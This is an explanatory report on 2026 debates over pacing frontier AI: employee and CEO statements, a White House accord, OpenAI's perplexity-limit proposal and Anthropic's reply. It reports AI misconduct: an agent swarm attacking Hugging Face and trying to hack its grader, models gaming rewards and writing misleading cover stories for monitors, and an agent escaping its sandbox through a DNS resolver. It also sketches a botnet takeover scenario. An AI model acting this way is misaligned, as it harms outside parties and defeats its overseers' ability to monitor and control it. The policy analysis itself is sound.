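The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out at the end of July and has 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

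The signatories wanted the option to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They left open what level of risk would justify a slowdown, how large it should be and who would order it. This made the statement easy to sign, since people who disagree on those questions can still want the option. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

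People who run frontier companies or direct their research said they asked a government to help them slow down because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Anthropic had made much the same argument in February, when it withdrew its promise to pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

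The Institute for Progress, a think tank, tried to fill in what the statement had left out. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that if pacing becomes necessary, the government should first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and researchers out of the riskiest work and into safety research, defenses against AI-driven disruption and wider use of existing AI.

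CAISI, the federal body that tests models, would draft the thresholds after taking public input from companies and outside experts. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. They argue that only "democratically accountable leaders" have the legitimacy and power to move resources on this scale.

### Amodei's September essay

In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models and a government power to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On September 12, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons for changing his mind.

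One is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems are helping to build the next generation. He thinks this process could move too fast for people to control the results, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all.

The other is an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On August 26, METR published an investigation of the attack. In Amodei's summary, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

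Amodei worries about the same behavior in a more capable swarm. He thinks such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

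Anthropic's 2023 policy gave damage of that size as an example of a catastrophe. Like that policy, Amodei describes how bad the harm could be but not how probable it is. He doesn't say what chance of such an attack he would accept, or how far the chance would have to fall before companies could speed up again.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | What would happen | Who has to agree |
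|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders such as METR get ongoing, employee-like access to a company. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training methods | Each company for itself. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require it of the others |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | The industry, with government support |
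| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance | Governments, including China's |

Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies would be legally challenging, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product can violate antitrust law. Embedded evaluators come first because no company would trust its rivals' promises to slow down unless someone could check that they were kept.

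Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what companies would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. He believes one or two extra years of research on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The time would also let the public debate how society should use AI.

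This argument favors slowing down late, when there are advanced systems to study, as Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" does. Gan's model favors slowing down early, because a late pause leaves the world exposed to a model that is already dangerous. Gan and Amodei disagree about how far research on weaker models carries over to stronger ones. Gan assumes it carries over fully, while Amodei thinks research on the models of 2023 would have taught very little. If Amodei is right, the useful period for a slowdown is short. It begins when models become informative and ends when they become too dangerous to keep running.

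### Karpf's case against letting company heads decide

Leaders of other large AI companies soon added their support, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, is more skeptical in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

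Anthropic was ahead of its rivals at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that slows every company equally keeps the leader in front, and a rule that makes every company adopt Anthropic's existing testing practices requires the least change from Anthropic. Amodei himself says an advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. Karpf observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

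Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines, while evaluators would be at an AI company by invitation. Someone would also have to pay them. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earned similar salaries, the money would probably come from funders with a stake in the company, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed, more than modern bank supervisors.

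He also cites the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's February risk report suggests that it is more independent than Gyges claims, but Anthropic was free to ignore the criticism, which supports Gyges's point about authority.

Karpf goes too far in claiming that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked in June for a government veto over dangerous models, and his September plan relied on governments for two of its three steps. Karpf's narrower claim, that the companies shouldn't design the rules that will bind them, is harder to rebut. As an alternative, he cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could use existing law much more aggressively to hold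 AI companies liable for the harm their products cause, which wouldn't require any company's agreement.

### The White House accord

Trump invited the companies to Washington on September 29, which led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the accord takes its name from that term. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They committed their companies to four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

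| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models don't hack into systems |
| Internal checks | A separate team in the company | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
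| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company fixes any problems |

None of the four layers sets a level of acceptable risk. In the text quoted by Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a company wants its monitoring to catch 80 percent (an invented figure) of its agents' attempts to break into outside systems. If its internal team and the auditor both confirm that the monitoring does, and the board committee receives their reports, the company has kept its promise in full, even though nobody outside it has asked whether missing one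 attack in five is tolerable.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes how differently people in the room interpreted the accord. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as though the matter were settled.

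According to Basu, the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's internal team and board committee are meant to stop executives from ignoring such warnings, and they might. But the executives still employ the internal team and choose the auditor, and no outside body can penalize a company that ignores both.

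On October 4, Trump followed the accord with a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The force made a group of senior officials responsible for the subject, but it did not give the government the power to slow development that the September essay had asked for.

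### Employees who think the strongest models unsafe

By November, the argument extended to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be safely released. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

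The sources gave two technical reasons. First, companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at gaming the rewards, including by getting around safety measures when cheating scores higher. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if companies build models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Tests and safety cases would then be much less useful when the risk is greatest.

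Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Others were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, which could still sell products for business, science and mathematics. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would choose profits over safety.

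An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

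Anthropic is right about internal models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, so withholding those models did not prevent the attack. A model used only by staff can also speed up AI research, and it can be stolen. Keeping the best systems internal would give a few companies sole use of the most powerful AI, and the public would know even less about the risks it faced.

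The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't give the share of employees who hold these views. These employees are still best placed to know what the models do, but they have no authority over the decision. Bills before Congress would help a little. The FRONTIER Act, which Fist and colleagues summarize, would require companies to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would strengthen protections for employees who report dangers to the public.

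### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30, Amodei returned with an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is built on five principles, which Lifland quotes at length:

- Companies must assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private organizations that they license, must test frontier models.
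- Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators, who judge whether its safety practices are adequate and confirm that they work as described.
- A speed limit must prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
- The government must be able to pace the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit, the most specific of these, would require a company that finishes a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency make the wait much longer. The AI Futures Project had proposed the same kind of lag on research models in August, though its example was nine months. Amodei argues that a rule has to define which uses of AI it restricts, because AI companies have used AI for years to write routine code and filter data,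 and nobody objects to that.

For the frontier as a whole, Amodei thinks limiting research compute is less promising than blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. The government could block internal training and use as well as public releases if they posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", but it would have to follow a defined procedure to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. This would shift the decision about acceptable risk from companies to the state more than OpenAI's June blueprint or any American law does. An agency would still have to decide what "unacceptable" means. Lifland expects those judgments to be contested under any procedure because risk assessment is so immature, but prefers government control to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

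The outline also addresses much of Karpf's complaint that the evaluators would be there by invitation, because the law would require them and a government veto would back them. It does less to settle who pays them.

Anthropic has taken some steps voluntarily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026). Parekh adds that Reuters noted that 14 days is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the measures to cost the company much.

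Amodei also defends Anthropic's decision to build dangerous technology at all. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He says that Anthropic, by building carefully and succeeding, pushes its rivals to compete on safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

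He admits a tension in this strategy. Anthropic influences other companies most when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. The record is mixed, since other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, but the largest developers, including Anthropic, later retreated from their pledges to pause.

### Whether a slowdown in one country is enough

Amodei writes that with the right choices, people can make the risks of AI "very small", though never zero. He doesn't put a number on "very small", just as Anthropic's risk reports don't put one on "very low". Lifland objects that Amodei seems to expect to achieve this with little help from other countries. Lifland thinks researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the research, and that the work would take longer than the American lead over China will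 last.

Lifland also estimated how long Amodei's measures would delay more dangerous systems. The estimates are medians from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait, in force from January 2027 and applied to every improvement | About 2 months to AI that fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
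| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to the first stage of training one model, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

The wait delays the later milestone more because AI does a growing share of the research, so having to use an older model slows the work more. Delaying one training run achieves little because the company's researchers keep making discoveries in the meantime and can use them when the run starts. On these estimates, the proposed law would gain at most five months and Anthropic's own wait about one. Amodei's September essay had called for a year or two. He could reply that an agency could lengthen the wait and that the other principles would add to the delay.

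Even two years might satisfy Amodei but not Lifland. If each year of safety research cuts the hazard to about 36 percent of its previous level, as in Gan's illustrative figures, two years cut it to about 13 percent. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which would fall to about 0.18. The probability would then be 1 − *e*⁻⁰·¹⁸, or roughly 16 percent, ignoring the danger during the wait itself. That is much lower, but still far from very small. For people who start from a 5 percent risk, the same two years would bring it below 1 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is now and how fast research can make it safer, neither of which anyone has measured.

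Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the Americans are serious. The two governments could then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". Anthropic would judge when that condition was met, as it would have under the promise it withdrew in February, but the new promise lacks the earlier one's list of capabilities that would trigger a stop.

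### The case against slowing down at all

Trump's administration has been the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. On the day of the accord, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. In this view, companies already have good reasons to make AI safe. Huang, whose company sells most of the chips, said at the White House that "trust and innovation are not in conflict", because companies earn trust by being safe. This repeats the optimists' argument about the alignment tax, which works for faults that customers notice, but no customer had bought the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

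Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would cure most causes of death and a slowdown postponed those cures by a year, Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day would imply up to 62 million deaths. A slowdown aimed at AI research would probably postpone cures by less than that, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing models. Pacing proposals that shift computing power from research to customers might even deliver some benefits sooner.

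Fist and colleagues find good empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but say it is less clear how much that will accelerate capabilities or create severe risks. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if the government does it badly. A new regulator might concentrate power in a few companies or put cautious ones at a disadvantage. They favor preparing anyway, partly because a public backlash against AI could otherwise produce worse policies, such as broad bans on new data centers. The measures they propose, such as more disclosure and a better-funded CAISI, would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small.

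The most politically powerful objection is that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down. Amodei shares this fear but doesn't conclude that the United States shouldn't slow down. According to Anthropic, democracies have a substantial lead in compute, the most important ingredient for frontier models, and can keep it if they don't make it easier for China to catch up. Amodei argued in his September essay that coordinated pacing could give companies time for safety work without giving up the American lead. He would therefore keep chip export controls while seeking safety agreements with China. He told reporters at the White House that "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

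If this is right, the size of a country's lead determines how much safety it can pursue, and chip sales to China shrink the US lead. Parekh notes in a later issue that Huang and Amodei have disagreed about China all year. The reply is also weaker against Lifland than against the administration. A lead of a year or so may allow the slowdown that Amodei has proposed, but not one lasting many years. Export controls might also make China less willing to sign the agreement that a longer slowdown would require, although they would give the United States something to offer in return.

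The prospects for such an agreement were poor in late 2026. During Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Even willing governments would struggle to check each other's compliance. Fist and colleagues report that the technologies for verifying how another country uses its AI chips are all immature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide are working on them. They warn that without such technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

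## OpenAI's proposed limit on capability and Anthropic's reply

On November 30, 2026, the day Amodei published his outline for legislation, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different way to pace the industry. They want AI companies to agree on how capable their models may become before safeguards catch up. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A company can calculate this score precisely, but nobody can yet calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic replied four days later with scores of its own and argued that a limit on perplexity would not be enough.

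### How perplexity and loss work

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model processes a huge amount of text and at each point assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose two models have processed "He poured the", and the text continues "tea into a cup". The table gives an invented probability from each model for each word of the continuation, and the negative of its natural logarithm.

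| Next word | Model A: probability | Model A: −ln | Model B: probability | Model B: −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.30 | 1.204 |
| into | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| a | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| cup | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Average (loss) | | 0.805 | | 0.628 |
| Exponential of the average (perplexity) | | 2.24 | | 1.87 |

A word with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss and an unlikely word adds a lot, so a lower loss means better predictions. Model A's perplexity of 2.24 means its predictions were about as uncertain, on average, as a choice between 2.24 equally likely words. Loss and perplexity rise and fall together. The figures in this debate are losses, even where people call them perplexity.

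Developers measure the loss of the pretrained model. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave like an assistant. The loss does not reflect anything the model learns from this later training.

### Why OpenAI treats prediction as a measure of intelligence

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a system to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit to store and a word with a probability of one quarter takes two, so better predictions make a smaller file. The four words above would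 take about 4.6 bits to store using Model A's predictions and about 3.6 using Model B's.

Good prediction also takes knowledge. For example, it is hard to guess the next line of a program without some grasp of what the program does. Pachocki thinks that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through better compression, and that companies could therefore use perplexity as a shared benchmark of general intelligence. The benchmark would work equally well whether people or AI systems did the research behind the model.

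Along with the essay, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began resolving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That drop in loss means the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric average) rose from about 37 percent to about 47 percent.

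Most of that improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift across the industry, from ever larger pretraining to reinforcement learning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's newest internal model has a lower loss than any model the company has released.

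Some of the acceleration may come from the way OpenAI measured it. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Recent models also train on more code than earlier ones, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the change.

### How the limit would work

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model gives the correct token a typical probability of about one half. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, and less than five months at the pace of 2026.

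He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse over the same period, as models become better at recognizing tests. He therefore wants companies to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which relies on the reasoning a model writes out. Companies would also agree on how to evaluate such models and look for holes in their safety cases.

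Suppose the companies set the first limit at a loss of 0.70, and the milestone is a monitor that catches 95 percent of planted sabotage without relying on written reasoning (both figures are invented). A company whose new model reaches a loss of 0.71 during pretraining stops the run. It can still improve the model it has with reinforcement learning, sell access to it and work on the monitor. Once a monitor passes the test, every company may continue to a second limit, perhaps 0.65, with its own milestone. This is close to the checks at each new level of capability that Carlsmith prefers to a single long pause.

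Pachocki did not propose a figure for the first limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes several OpenAI employees as saying he was not making a specific proposal. Pachocki later told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point."

### The statement by Altman and Brockman

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the idea company policy on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that a company should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and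 Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

A limit relative to human ability is broader than Pachocki's, which holds companies back until people can monitor what a model is doing and so mainly guards against a model with bad aims. Even a perfectly aligned system, which does exactly what its developers intended, could be beyond human control if it were far enough ahead of people. Such a system might run a country's power grid and hospitals much better than any official could. It might obey every order and explain its decisions truthfully, but no official could follow the explanations or run the services without it. The officials could still overrule it, but they would have no way of knowing when they should. Further alignment research would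 not solve this problem, because nothing is wrong with the system's aims. The gap between the system's abilities and people's would have to be smaller, which is a reason to let the limits rise as people become more capable.

Perplexity is an awkward measure for this purpose. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ", but unlike IQ, it doesn't measure ability relative to people, so a loss of 0.70 can't be expressed as a multiple of human ability. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A company could therefore know a model's loss precisely without knowing whether the model was too far ahead of people to control.

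Constantin notes that the statement gives no figure for the first limit and doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a company didn't comply. It also sets no deadline for companies to agree. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't explain how society would decide. The statement is therefore less specific than OpenAI's June blueprint, which named a federal agency and assigned it a role.

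In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, Downes (2026) calls the proposed limit a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that it does not permanently rule out any level of capability, and Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But a limit that companies may cross only after a real advance in monitoring could hold for years if the milestone were demanding and the research went badly.

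### OpenAI's pause in September

Altman and Brockman argue that rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind. They cite as evidence their decision to stop training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

The pause followed an escape on September 20, when OpenAI was testing an agent on an information-search task in a closed environment that should have had no internet access. The agent found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI had strengthened these environments only a month earlier, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks in late July because of that attack.

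This time OpenAI said it would not resume until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for others. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for recursive self-improvement, said it had stopped running its most capable models altogether. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company announced on October 23 that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

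The pause shows that a leading company can stop its most important work without waiting for its rivals, at least for a week and a half. It is weaker evidence for the proposed limits, because OpenAI stopped in response to a model's escape rather than a level of capability, and restarted once it had repaired the fault that the model exploited. A limit on the loss of future models would not have constrained this model. Rivals who had agreed to pause alongside OpenAI would also have needed to know that it had restarted, but OpenAI did not announce this until three weeks later.

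### Kaplan's case for and against loss

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes Pachocki's disclosure and replies with Anthropic's own loss curve, which Mowshowitz had called on the company to publish a few days earlier. The curve runs from the first Claude model to the most capable system in use inside Anthropic, and the loss falls over time, as OpenAI's does. Each company measures its models on its own code, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Kaplan says he wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he offers to work with other companies on shared measures.

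He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company can keep to a limit much more easily if it can predict when a model will reach it than if it finds out by testing the finished model. Lorica (2026) also observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while models have outgrown many benchmarks.

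Loss has a further advantage over training computation, the measure lawmakers have used so far. Better algorithms let a company build a stronger model with the same computation, so a limit on computation gradually stops working. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is below the threshold in California's law. Better pretraining algorithms lower the loss directly, so a limit on loss takes them into account.

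Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number.

| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
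| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher because OpenAI gave it far more reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss usually provides "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A regulator needs an upper bound for a safety limit, but a loss of 0.90 guarantees only a minimum level of capability.

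He also objects that companies can change the figure without changing what a model can do. They could do so by changing how they set up training or format the test, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese news site.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps starting from smaller pretrained models. "That may be a more dangerous path," he writes. The employees who spoke to Axios in November had already described how such training can teach models to get around safety measures. The limit is meant to allow time for better monitoring, but it could encourage training that makes models harder to monitor.

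Kaplan would therefore add three measures to loss:

- a score for the finished model's overall capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research

Outside auditors working inside each company would verify the figures, including those for models the public cannot use. Kaplan also links these measures to Amodei's proposal that a company wait before using a new model for its research.

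The disagreement with OpenAI is smaller than it looks. Pachocki had written of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan specifies those other measurements. The test of evading monitors is the most useful, because a model would have to evade them to escape control. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research will be harder to agree on, since Anthropic has already redefined its own version of that threshold. Companies would also have to negotiate a level for each of the four measures, and a rule for cases where a model passes one and fails another.

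### How much a limit on perplexity would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, he measured the loss of the pretrained model, adjusted for differences in how models divide up text. He fitted an equation that predicts a finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the model's release date.

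Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. That is 52 percent as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. With such a limit, the best models would gain about 14 points over two years instead of 27.

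The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text or other material instead of code. This makes it less likely that loss on code is misleading, although it doesn't settle the question for OpenAI's models.

Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies. His sample is small and leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. More importantly, none of the developers in the sample was working under a limit. If they could not improve models through pretraining, they would put more money and talent into other methods, and progress at a fixed loss would probably be faster than in his data.

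Kaplan's figures suggest that it can be much faster. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, and the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's version of the index may not use the same scale and the arrival of reasoning models was an unusual leap. But Ivanov studied only reasoning models, so his estimate leaves out the kind of leap that would most undermine a limit.

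Half the speed would still be a large reduction, and Ivanov acknowledges that it may be better than nothing, or even the right amount. But it would manage the rate of progress rather than set the stopping point Pachocki asked for, and companies would not know the rate in advance.

### Ways around the limit

A limit on perplexity would reward companies for making their models look less capable than they are, the opposite of the incentive most benchmarks create. In an extreme case, a company could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give a probability of zero to every word containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,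 expect subtler ones. They suggest that auditors examine the company's training methods and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities that the company has hidden.

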